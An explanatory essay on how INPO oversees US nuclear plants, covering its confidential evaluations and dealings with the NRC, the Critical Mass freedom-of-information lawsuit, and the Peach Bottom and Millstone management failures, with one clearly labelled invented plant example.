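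The same data can show a trend that staff at a single plant would not notice. Between 1999 and 2003 the number of main generator failures that cut output or prolonged a shutdown doubled across the industry, and scrams caused by generator faults rose from about two a year to about five. In 2004 INPO began sending specialists to examine generators, who typically spent a week preparing and a week at the plant. When scrams of all kinds rose in late 2023 and early 2024, INPO's analysts traced the equipment failures to four systems, including feedwater and the main transformers. Plant staff could not have solved the problem alone, because some of the fixes had to come from head offices and suppliers.

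### An invented example: Elm Bend

Elm Bend is an invented plant with one reactor, and all the details here are made up. Two years ago INPO rated it 2. The report included one area for improvement in maintenance, because mechanics were rebuilding pumps without checking shaft alignment, which the written procedure required. The managers promised refresher training and delivered it.

Since then, bearings have failed on two feedwater pumps, and the second failure caused a scram. The staff reported both failures to INPO. The continuum leader remembers the earlier finding, moves Elm Bend from Monitoring to Augmented Monitoring, and expands the upcoming site visit from four people to eight, including two maintenance supervisors from other utilities.

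On the third day one of these supervisors watches a crew rebuild a spare pump. The mechanics skip the alignment check because the gauge is in another building. Their own supervisor signs the form in his office without having seen the work. The visitor then reviews 50 recent repair records and finds that crews had to repeat 11 of the repairs within a year. The control room operators handle a simulated loss of feedwater without a mistake, so the team has no reason to think they have the same problem.

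The previous team already wrote that mechanics skip alignment checks, and that led to training in something the mechanics knew how to do. So this time the evaluators ask why nobody stopped the crew. Supervisors say that their managers judge them on finishing jobs on schedule and never ask how often they visit the work. The evaluators give this as the cause in their new finding and record that the earlier correction failed. Because the pumps are in the secondary loop, perhaps no one has broken a federal rule, and an NRC inspector might have had nothing to write.

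At the closing meeting, the chief executive hears that Elm Bend is now rated 3. His managers reply in writing that supervisors will spend half of each shift with their crews and that repeat repairs will count against them as heavily as late ones. INPO arranges for the maintenance manager of a better plant to spend a week there. Its analysts send reports of the bearing failures to other owners of the same pump, and NEIL's staff read the evaluation. When the accrediting board next considers the mechanics' training, it will ask why a refresher course changed nothing. At the conference, the chief executive sees his company on the slide listing those rated 3.

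Two years later a full team arrives, and one of its members asks to watch a pump rebuild. If the mechanics fetch the gauge, the team closes the finding. If they don't, it is the third time the problem has come up, and INPO's president writes to the chief executive.

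## Who may see INPO's findings: Critical Mass v. NRC and the agreement with the regulator

INPO sends its report on a plant to the owner and lets NEIL's staff read it, but the public never sees it. Members promise not to pass evaluation reports outside their own companies, and INPO says that members avoid involving INPO or its documents in lawsuits. NRC inspectors may read the evaluations, but they may not take them away or use them to punish anyone. INPO and the NRC worked out these terms over many years, and a public-interest group went to court to make public some of the information they exchanged.

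### What the NRC may read

INPO and the NRC have worked under a written agreement since at least 1982, and the current one dates from December 2022. An earlier version, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), shows how the exchange works. The agreement is not a contract, and the commissioners may depart from it when they think their legal duties require it. INPO "expects" each utility to let NRC inspectors read its evaluation report at the plant, and NRC managers can read final reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta. An NRC employee may also accompany an evaluation team if the host utility agrees, though regional staff do not normally do this in their own region.

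The two staffs also meet to exchange information, and the NRC publishes the minutes. INPO may not use these meetings to advise the NRC on policy. If it did, it might count as an official advisory committee, which a separate federal law regulates.

After an inspector reads an evaluation, the NRC usually leaves INPO to get the problems it found corrected. The NRC steps in only over a significant safety problem that it has no other reasonable way to deal with. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, studied the practice in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Until August 1990 the NRC let its resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, decide which INPO reports to read. That April, a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without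 reviewing certain INPO reports on it. In August the NRC began requiring resident inspectors to read every evaluation, compare it with the agency's own findings, and check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. The inspectors still could not keep the reports, copy them for colleagues or base regulatory action on them.

The ban on keeping copies also protects the reports from public disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds, but the NRC does not hold an evaluation that its inspector reads in the utility's office and hands back. NRC staff told GAO that they would release any INPO report in their possession if the law required it, so the safest way to keep the evaluations secret was to avoid possessing them.

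Federal rules require companies to report certain defects and violations to the NRC. When INPO's staff find one, they tell the plant's managers, who decide whether the company must report it. If a report is required and they do not make one, INPO must ensure that somebody does. This duty does not cover bad management that breaks no rule, for which INPO has to rely on its own forms of pressure. Such management was much of the trouble at Peach Bottom, over which INPO dealt with the NRC in the late 1980s.

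### How far the NRC leans on INPO

Two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, had asked for the 1991 audit because they worried that the NRC was leaving its own work to INPO. GAO's auditors searched the NRC's files, interviewed staff at both organizations and found no evidence that the agency was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC staff could not name a case in which reading an evaluation had led them to act. They called INPO's findings very general and said that resident inspectors usually already knew about any serious problem. In 1985, by contrast, GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* had faulted the NRC for not using INPO's evaluations when it planned inspections.

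The 1991 auditors did find an older case in which INPO partly replaced the NRC. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to examine how well utilities managed their plants. They visited three plants in the 1979 fiscal year, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut these visits to between three and six a year because INPO had started making similar ones, which the NRC staff responsible thought were more comprehensive. The NRC's visits were a small part of its inspection work, but they had also served as a check on INPO.

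The NRC ended the visits in 1986 for a reason unrelated to INPO. A team had inspected Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984, and the plant later lost its feedwater system through a series of equipment failures and operator errors. NRC staff concluded that inspections of management controls had not detected the potential for such failures. They began examining individual safety systems instead, from design through testing, and looked at management only when they found a problem. INPO's early visits may have had the same weakness if they were as similar to the NRC's as NRC staff thought, although INPO's evaluators also watch work on the equipment.

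GAO's main criticism was that NRC staff dropped some public warnings because INPO had already told the industry. When the staff found a problem that might affect several plants, they could send the owners an information notice, which anyone could read. They issued about 90 a year and dropped about 12 over two years for this reason. In February 1990, for example, they were drafting a notice about relief valves at three plants. The valves had wrongly set nozzles and could leak badly enough to disable the safety system they were attached to. INPO sent out its own report first, and the NRC staff judged it sufficient. Operators got the warning, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might be a general one.

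GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent. The 2007 agreement bars the NRC from withholding a notice solely because INPO has covered the subject, but it still lets the NRC treat INPO's coverage as one factor in the decision.

The NRC relies on INPO most openly in training, where it accepts INPO accreditation as meeting the federal rule and monitors the accreditation process. In its report on training for 2022 and 2023, the NRC recorded that every operating plant had accredited programmes. It also scheduled a public meeting with INPO for 26 August 2026 to discuss accreditation. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO". Outsiders can see the results, but because every plant passes, they can learn little from them about how hard it is to pass. The 12 programmes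 that the accrediting board put on probation in 2006 are better evidence that it can be strict.

### The Critical Mass lawsuit

INPO's reports on events and equipment failures reached the NRC by another route. INPO had sent the agency copies since 1982, on the understanding that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's permission. Because these reports were in the NRC's files, people could request them.

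In June 1982 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, requested nineteen categories of documents, and the NRC (1982) identified INPO event reports among the documents it held. In 1984 the group requested those reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside, and the group sued.

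The Act does not define "confidential". The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, had defined it in 1974, in a case about businesses operating in national parks. Commercial information was confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The dispute over INPO's reports mainly concerned the first condition.

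Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the NRC in 1986. He accepted that the agency could force utilities to hand over the reports, but he thought voluntary reports would be more candid, accurate and timely. An appeals panel reversed him in 1987, in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice. The panel reasoned that publication would not cut off the NRC's supply of reports, because the agency could compel utilities to provide them. The NRC would instead have to show that reports it did not get voluntarily might be less valuable.

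INPO then joined the case, and Jackson ruled for the NRC again in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. This time he reasoned that publication would damage the agency's efficiency and its cooperation with INPO. A second D.C. Circuit panel rejected that reasoning in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991). It wanted testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. The full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's ruling, so the request for testimony lapsed.

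In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit decided for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that a company must supply, but set an easier test for commercial information supplied voluntarily. Such information is confidential if the supplier does not customarily release that kind of information to the public. The agency has to prove the custom, but not that publication would do any harm. The majority reasoned that disclosure could make compelled information less reliable, but could stop volunteers from supplying any information at all. INPO's reports passed the new test easily.

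Critical Mass had warned the judges that such a rule would invite collusion, because an agency and an industry that both wanted secrecy could agree on voluntary submission of information the agency had the power to demand. The group alleged that this had already happened, and that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority did not decide whether that was true, but answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public.

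Ginsburg, now in the minority, objected that a company could make its information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that judges would no longer ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also thought the Act was meant to make public exactly this kind of report, since the reports would help people judge how well the NRC had responded to known hazards. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

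The Supreme Court considered the meaning of "confidential" in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received in food stamp payments, and a grocers' trade association fought the request. The Court rejected the rule that publication must threaten substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether that promise is required. Three justices, including Ginsburg, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

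That decision rejected the main part of the 1974 test, which the D.C. Circuit had kept for compulsory information. INPO's event reports seem at least as safe from disclosure as before, since INPO keeps them private and the NRC has agreed to protect them. The collusion argument is weaker now, because information that a company must supply can also qualify without proof of competitive harm. A requester does have one argument that Critical Mass lacked, because since 2016 the Act has required an agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it withholds a record.

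### The argument for secrecy

INPO's officials told GAO that they kept evaluations private because evaluators depend on what people at the plant tell them, and they expected people to say less if the reports were public. They also said that INPO measures plants against a standard of excellence, so even a good plant gets a list of shortcomings. A utility that had to answer for such a list in public might become defensive and go back to doing only what the rules require. The restrictions on the NRC serve the same purpose, since a manager who admits a weakness to an INPO team has some assurance that the NRC will not use the team's report as the basis for a fine.

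INPO's reports were tactful when it sent them to the whole industry, and Ellis described franker discussion after it stopped, which suggests that who reads the findings affects candour. An industry-sponsored study by the consultants Towers Perrin in 1994 found that most utilities feared retribution from the NRC and were reluctant to talk openly with it. Utilities had an interest in saying so, but the reluctance they described is the problem that INPO's confidentiality is meant to avoid.

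None of this shows how mechanics or control room operators would behave if INPO published its findings, which is what the 1991 panel wanted to know. The majority in 1992 thought it "a matter of common sense" that sources would stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidences. That is a reasonable guess about INPO as an organisation, but it is less obviously right about a mechanic, who may care more about whether his name appears than about who reads the report.

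Utilities must report many events, including reactor shutdowns, directly to the NRC, and those reports are public. GAO noted that much of the factual information about an event was therefore already available despite INPO's secrecy. The public does not see INPO's analysis of what went wrong or its opinion of the people in charge.

### What outsiders cannot check

Critics care most about that opinion, because only INPO's judgements would show how strict it is. The best-known attack is *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, published in 1996 by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington. Its title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. Most of the critique concerns the NRC's slowness in fixing known safety problems, but it also asks what INPO is hiding and warns that "Secrecy breeds suspicion". It claims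 that the NRC often relies on INPO's reports in its own investigations, but it gives no example, and GAO had looked for evidence of this five years earlier and found none.

The group had a stronger case at Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee. In 1992 the plant's staff found that its radiation monitors had been unreliable for nearly fifteen years and would probably not have triggered until a significant amount of radiation had escaped. Both the NRC and INPO had audited the plant and missed the fault. The NRC's inspection reports are public and show what its inspectors examined, but no one outside the industry and the NRC can find out whether INPO's evaluators tested the monitors badly or never looked at them.

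The critique also questions INPO's independence. More than half of its twelve directors then sat on the board of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body. In the mid-1990s INPO complained that NRC staff, particularly in the regions, were intruding on plant management. According to the Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*, the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. Selin also accused INPO of "lobbying". The NRC thought INPO had overstepped by complaining about a particular NRC manager on behalf of a particular utility. The complaint may have been justified, but INPO was advocating for a company it was supposed to judge.

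Critical Mass eventually obtained what it said were INPO's confidential evaluations for 1992 and 1993. It would not say how it got them, and the Los Angeles Times could not confirm that they were genuine (*Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). The group compared them with the NRC's public reports and found that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO listed. INPO had 35 findings on operator training and qualification, and the NRC had addressed 13 of them.

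An NRC spokesman replied that INPO looks at matters beyond safety and naturally finds more. That is reasonable for a body that measures plants against excellence, but less convincing about training, which affects how operators respond in an emergency. Perhaps the NRC had less to say about training because it already accepted INPO's accreditation. Two years earlier, NRC staff had assured GAO that resident inspectors usually knew of the safety problems in INPO's reports. Both accounts could be true if the missing findings were minor, or if inspectors knew of them and left them out of the public reports, but nobody can tell which without reading the evaluations. The same difficulty applies to the NRC's 2026 plan to cut its own inspections, which its chairman defends by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

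## Peach Bottom, 1987: years of warnings, then the removal of a company's leaders

One set of INPO's confidential judgements became public. In January 1988 Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. He attached ratings, field notes and private letters going back to 1984, and he wanted the NRC to see them. The company's president forwarded them to the agency with a covering letter (Austin, 1988). The documents show in detail how INPO dealt with a poorly performing operator, though Pate had assembled them to make a case against the company's executives.

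### Three years of warnings

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time in December 1984 and found its performance declining. At the closing meeting INPO gave Lee Everett, the chief executive, a paper on matters too subjective for the formal report. Managers and supervisors at many levels would not confront people who did poor work. Plant managers thought somebody above them might overrule them if they enforced higher standards.

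The next team came a year later, sooner than usual. It recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. Some operators working outside the control room were reading unauthorised material on shift. INPO rated the plant 5, the lowest grade, which it had given to only three others of the 44 plants it had evaluated since the previous visit. It also questioned whether the company was meeting its obligations as a member.

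Company managers came to the closing meeting on 7 January 1986 ready to argue. They successfully challenged four or five items, and the discussion then focused on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that the company's managers were using their knowledge to defend the status quo, as they had after earlier evaluations. He thought nothing would improve until Everett himself told the organisation that it had to change. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, and that the managers had questioned debatable findings to help INPO improve its inspections. He agreed that the plant needed significant improvement and promised not to rest until INPO rated it among the best.

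On 18 March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom moved control rods incorrectly, an error that can damage the fuel. In December 1983 INPO had written to its members about a run of such mistakes, and it had followed up with a report and recommendations. The plant's training coordinator had put that report on the operators' monthly reading list, but the operations engineer had taken it off. INPO's reviewer thought that the training programme already covered the subject and that training was not a major factor. Pate still raised the point with Everett and Austin in person.

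A small INPO team returned in April to check progress. As the team watched the control room, the engineer who advised the shift kicked the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, making the operator's legs buckle. Another time, the engineer threw a pad of paper at an operator. The supervisors who saw the horseplay did not correct him.

The NRC was giving the company much the same message. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for errors by four licensed operators and wrote to Everett about the complacency behind them. In its periodic assessment, the agency criticised management for a "defensive attitude", and in November its chairman met Everett privately. The company responded with an improvement programme in 1985 and a larger one in 1986. After its evaluation in October 1986, INPO saw some progress and raised the rating to 4. It also noted that repeated or unresolved findings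 had fallen only from 26 in 1984 to 25 and then 23.

### Asleep in the control room

Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work on the shifts and help make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing and, when that changed nothing, told the NRC. Stello (1988), the NRC's most senior staff official, writes in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the agency's investigators first confirmed information they had received. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to stop operating because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

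In May the company told INPO that essentially every control room operator faced an allegation of sleeping or inattention at some point in the preceding months. In December INPO asked to see the company's interviews. Austin resisted, then let one INPO manager read them at headquarters. They filled about seven inches of paper, with no written analysis. Witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there with the reactors at power. They also described video games, rubber band fights, and a crew that laughed as it threw a quality inspector out of the room. These were allegations by individual witnesses, but they came from several kinds of employee and contractor.

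INPO's evaluators had seen the slack supervision but had not discovered the sleeping. A team on a scheduled two-week visit is unlikely to find an operator asleep, but engineers who worked the same shifts for months had a much better chance. Pate thought it ironic that the company's trouble came from trying to improve the control room with outsiders, whose presence had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right that the operators resented the outsiders, but the outsiders also exposed the problem.

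### From the plant to the boardroom

Shortly after the shutdown, Everett asked Pate for help, and INPO formed a panel of four executives from other utilities and one INPO staff member. On 7 August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and faulted headquarters only for being slow to recognise the problems. It required the operators to undergo psychological assessment. Pate had observed crews at every commercial plant of this general type in the country, and he thought they were much alike. If Peach Bottom's operators behaved worse, he argued, management had created the conditions for it. He expected the operators to ask why nobody was assessing the managers.

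Pate made this argument on 28 August to a committee of the company's directors, at the committee's request. He said that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the improvements were unlikely to last without fundamental change at headquarters. The industry panel agreed.

Austin went to Atlanta on 10 September to rebut the criticism. He said outside consultants had found that the problems were confined to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultants' president telephoned Pate to say that the problems originated in the corporate organisation, and that he had clearly told the company's two top executives so weeks earlier. Pate took this as another example of executives who could not or would not face the problem, though he did not accuse either man of dishonesty.

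On 14 September Everett and Austin presented the plan to the NRC's commissioners in public. Lando Zech, the chairman, told them that their corporate management problems were as serious as those at the plant and that he was nowhere near authorising a restart. Austin later told a panel member that the reaction was about what he had expected and was one of the necessary hurdles.

INPO's team found many of the old problems still there that month, and the rating went back to 5. The evaluators reopened 25 recommendations that the plant had recorded as complete, all drawn from accidents and failures elsewhere. More than 6,000 maintenance requests were open. At headquarters, two managers told INPO that lessons from other plants would reach the right people but might take up to three years, and neither seemed concerned. When INPO reported its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was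 telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of the directors' committee, with copies for every board member. He called the conduct at Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company had removed or otherwise penalised operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently nobody at headquarters. Pate wrote that this made scapegoats of the operators, and that people at other plants would notice. He recommended holding managers accountable and bringing in enough outsiders to change the company, since the same managers would probably behave as before in new positions. In a separate letter he asked Everett to send copies to the insurer NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials.

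In the covering letter to the NRC, dated 29 January, Austin maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues", but he also wrote that he, Everett and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group, Austin resigned on 3 February, after the press had reported INPO's criticism. Two weeks later another utility, Public Service Electric and Gas, lent Philadelphia Electric one of its executives, Corbin McNeill, to run Philadelphia Electric's nuclear operations.

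Everett's departure was gentler. According to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988), the company announced on 7 March that Joseph Paquette would become president a week later and succeed Everett as chief executive after the annual meeting on 13 April. It also made McNeill's appointment permanent. The company called Everett's departure a retirement, and according to its announcement, which the NRC also kept, he would stay on the board as chairman of its executive committee.

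Paquette took a different approach with the regulator. Within days of taking over, he told officials that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988). That year the agency fined the company more than it had ever fined a utility, as it acknowledged in a letter to a state official (NRC, 1988). It also penalised some employees individually. The NRC considered whether managers had known about the sleeping, and in April 1989 it decided against further enforcement. Both reactors were still idle then, more than two years after the order, and returned to service later in 1989.

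### Who removed the executives

Rees writes that INPO helped end the careers of the company's leaders, partly by passing damaging information to the NRC. The letters support his account of January 1988 and show that INPO worked through the company, with its knowledge. It is less clear whether INPO had told the NRC anything earlier. When the trade newsletter Inside NRC asked in September 1987, INPO's spokeswoman would not say. In any case, the information that led to the shutdown came from the General Electric engineers, and Pate's letter came more than nine months after the shutdown order.

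The timing gives some support to the view that peer pressure can bring down a chief executive. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 and its chairman berated the executives in September, yet both men were still in office at the start of 1988. Pate then told the directors, with evidence, that top management was at fault. Within eight weeks one man had resigned and the other had announced his retirement. Directors could dismiss the regulator as an adversary, but it was harder to dismiss a body that their own company belonged to and that executives from well-run utilities backed.

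But when the directors read Pate's letter, two of their reactors were shut down and could not restart without the NRC's permission. In September, unnamed sources had told Inside NRC that a company might have to change its senior management to get that permission. One source thought the industry might have to find a "sacrificial utility" to show it was serious about reform. Rees may well be right about INPO's part in the outcome, but the NRC had created the situation in which INPO's opinion could lead to an executive's removal.

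INPO's record looks much worse in the years before the shutdown. It used most of the pressures it had, including early evaluations, the lowest rating, follow-up visits and personal letters from its president. Everett answered politely, but the pressure did not prevent the shutdown. The insurance link did not help either. Since November 1984, NEIL had required the company to let it see INPO's evaluations, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown. Most awkwardly for INPO, it raised the plant's rating less than five months before the NRC closed the plant.

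Like INPO, the NRC had correctly identified weak management, and its milder measures had not produced much change either. The agency had fined the company, criticised its managers in writing and summoned them to meetings. Gallo's *Enforcement History*, an internal NRC memorandum, lists the formal enforcement actions it had also taken against the plant since 1981. But the NRC could stop the company from running its reactors, while INPO could only have asked it to stop.

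INPO could also have gone to the company's directors sooner. Until August 1987, every warning in Pate's chronology went to the executives, who had the most reason to play it down. There is no sign that INPO approached the directors in January 1986, when the plant got its first 5 and both reactors were still licensed to run. Peach Bottom therefore shows that three years of pressure on the executives was not enough, but not whether a board would remove a chief executive on the word of his peers alone.

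### Going over the chief executive's head

At Peach Bottom, Pate met the directors only because their committee asked him to, five months after the NRC had acted. By 2007, INPO had an escalation procedure that let it go to a member's directors without waiting for an invitation.

Peach Bottom showed most clearly why INPO needed such a step, but the industry was already moving that way. The rating sheet that Everett received in October 1987 carried a note strongly urging each chief executive to show it to his directors. INPO had committed to urging this in response to an industry report on leadership. The arrangement was weak because it relied on an executive to deliver his own bad grade. The sheet also mentioned a procedure, approved by INPO's board, for asking a company to shut down or not restart a plant that lacked an adequate margin of safety. Although a rating of 5 meant that the margin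 was "measurably reduced", Pate's chronology records no such request to Philadelphia Electric before the NRC's order.

Going to the NRC remained a more delicate step, because INPO's duty to get defects and violations reported does not cover a chief executive's defensiveness. In 1988 Pate avoided this problem by asking Everett to give the NRC the letter himself. If Everett had refused, INPO would have had to choose between keeping its promise of confidentiality and giving the NRC its warning.

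## Millstone, 1996: a respected operator declines and an employee exposes it

Northeast Utilities, New England's largest power company, ran three reactors at Millstone in Waterford, Connecticut. It had once been among the country's leading nuclear operators, but by the spring of 1998 all three reactors had been shut down for more than two years, and none could restart without the approval of the NRC's commissioners. Outsiders have only a few leaked INPO findings on Millstone, compared with a thick file of INPO's private letters on Peach Bottom. One of the company's own engineers brought Millstone's problems into the open.

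### The low-cost strategy

In the mid-1980s Northeast's management set out to become the cheapest producer in its market, a strategy then in fashion with consulting firms. In their 2001 paper *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, the Yale researchers MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that executives kept cutting nuclear costs for a decade despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public. They think the executives ignored a growing risk that the NRC would close the plants, because a closure would hurt shareholders, customers and the public much more than management. The board was supposed to look after the shareholders, but it did not restrain the strategy. MacAvoy and Rosenthal infer the motive from the sequence of events, and they allow that nobody may have meant to wreck the company. They followed the paper with a book, *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2004).

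Competition made low costs more urgent. When state commissions based rates on costs, a utility could usually recover extra maintenance spending from its customers, but a company selling at a market price cannot count on that. By the early 1990s utilities expected market pricing, and some wanted it. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes much of the push for deregulation to companies trying to escape their debts from building nuclear plants.

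Donald Miller, a senior vice president at Northeast, thought Millstone would survive only "if we start running them like a business", according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors* (1996). The company planned to cut a third of its 3,000 nuclear workers over five years. Its chief executive, Bernard Fox, said the cuts would not undermine safety. Time also reported that Northeast reduced the bonuses of employees who got in the way of productivity. The company replied that it had a second set of bonuses for people who raised safety issues.

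### Heat in the fuel pool

Every year or two a reactor shuts down so workers can replace part of its fuel, typically about a third. They move the used fuel into the spent-fuel pool, a deep tank of water that cools it and absorbs its radiation. At Millstone's Unit 1, crews routinely moved the entire core into the pool and later put back the fuel they wanted to reuse. Many plants did the same, because maintenance is safer inside an empty reactor vessel.

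The sooner after shutdown a crew moves used fuel into the pool, the more decay heat the pool has to absorb. Northeast's safety report, the document in which a company shows the NRC that its plant is safe, covered two cases. In the normal case, workers moved a third of the core 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own cooling system could remove the heat. In the abnormal case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and a second system, which normally cools the reactor after shutdown, was also needed.

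In ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991, the crews began moving the whole core before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those they began before 150. Plant logs showed that they had once started after 65. Replacement electricity cost the company $500,000 a day, according to *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, Christianity Today's later profile of the engineer who complained. At that price, starting at 65 hours instead of 250 saved nearly $4 million. The profile gives a larger saving, two weeks of downtime.

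The NRC's final decision, its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), cited Northeast for moving fuel early without calculating whether the pool could take the heat. The NRC did not object to moving the whole core, which it had long encouraged as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns. In most of these refuellings the heat exceeded what the pool's own cooling equipment could remove, and for years crews made up the difference by connecting the second system without a written procedure. The pool never exceeded its temperature limit, so the early moves did no actual harm, but the NRC still concluded that Northeast had shown "careless disregard" for the rules.

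### George Galatis's complaint

In March 1992 George Galatis, who had worked for Northeast for almost ten years, had to order a part for a heat exchanger in the pool's cooling system. He checked the safety report for the pool's heat load and found no calculation for what the crews were actually doing. He calculated that they were adding nearly three times as much heat as the company had analysed. Northeast also had to show that the pool would stay cool if its most important cooling system failed, but it had analysed the failure of a less important one instead. Galatis wanted to tell the NRC at once. A colleague, George Betancourt, agreed with him about the pool but warned that reporting it would make him "dogmeat", Time reported.

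Galatis first raised the problem within the company, in a June 1992 memo, and managers did nothing about it for three months. In early 1993 he asked them to bring in a consultant, Holtec International, which agreed with him and later warned that losing the main cooling system could heat the pool to 216 degrees Fahrenheit, just above boiling. That October he wrote to Fox, then the company's president. Northeast hired a second firm, which also agreed with Galatis. The third consultant, a retired NRC official named Jim Partlow, spent four hours questioning Galatis about his motives, then read the technical reports and recommended that the company show him its appreciation.

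Eric DeBarba, the vice president who handled the complaint, told Time that the calculations were too cautious, that the pool had never boiled and that the staff would have plenty of time to fix any problem. He called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion. The NRC later found that nothing harmful had happened, which gives him some support on the size of the risk. But the company needed an analysis before it moved fuel early, and its managers could not produce one.

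Northeast reported the problem to the NRC in October 1993 but left out the dates of at least seven early fuel moves. In April 1994 Galatis went to the agency himself. An investigator took months to contact him and then discussed his complaint with Northeast, a breach of confidence that the NRC called inadvertent. Galatis said the company marked down his performance review and sent his personnel file to its lawyers. DeBarba told Time he was unaware of any harassment.

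In the summer of 1995 Northeast asked the NRC to change its licence so that it could move the whole core as a normal practice. The request included the cooling improvements that Galatis had wanted for three years. On 21 August Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the agency to refuse the change and suspend the licence for 60 days. New England newspapers covered the story. The NRC approved the change on 9 November, days after Unit 1 shut down for refuelling.

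### The watch list and the cover of Time

Norton, the NRC's acting inspector general, presented his preliminary findings at a public meeting on 5 December, according to *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996), a paper by the agency's most senior staff official. NRC inspectors at the plant and headquarters staff had known that crews moved the whole core, but had not realised that this could break the licence conditions. Norton found no conspiracy with the company. "The agency completely failed," he told *Time*. Eight days after the meeting, the NRC told Northeast to explain under oath how it would run Unit 1 within its licence.

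In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list of plants that needed extra attention. Northeast shut down Unit 2 in February as the investigations widened. Time's article appeared on 4 March, with Galatis on the cover, and Unit 3 shut down later that month. The NRC had already begun to act before the article appeared, but the article turned a regional dispute into a national one. It also put pressure on the NRC's new chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, who conceded to Time that "the ball got dropped" and said it would not happen again. In June the NRC moved the reactors to Category 3 on the watch list, so none could restart without the commissioners' approval.

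By then the fuel pool was only one of many problems. An NRC-appointed review group (NRC, 1996) studied how Millstone treated employees who raised concerns. It found that, for at least several years, managers had not tolerated dissent. Most of the complaints mattered little for safety, but many involved potentially important problems with procedures and quality checks, and a few proved significant. The group also criticised the NRC's own staff, some of whom saw such complaints as a distraction from more important work.

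The group wrote that none of its findings was new, since every problem had already reached Northeast's management. A company task group had described the lack of trust between staff and managers in August 1991. Another internal report, which the director of engineering presented to Fox that year and Time later obtained, warned of a "cultural problem" and of managers who tolerated deliberate rule-breaking. Yet in April 1992 Northeast wrote to the NRC that it was gratified by a review that, in the company's reading, had found a general atmosphere of trust. Fox's explanation to Time was that "making fundamental change in a complex, technical environment is really hard".

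### The price of the shutdown

In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, the largest in its history according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Detroit Edison*, a news digest. Nearly half, $1 million, was for failing to correct known problems. The agency blamed plant and corporate managers for a deficient safety culture in the letter accompanying its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997). It had also fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised concerns.

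The shutdown cost far more than the $2.1 million in fines. Replacement power, at $500,000 a day, matched the fines in about four days and comes to roughly $365 million over two years with no reactor running, excluding repairs. The company's share price fell by more than a third in 1996, and shareholders sued executives and directors for failing to oversee the plant.

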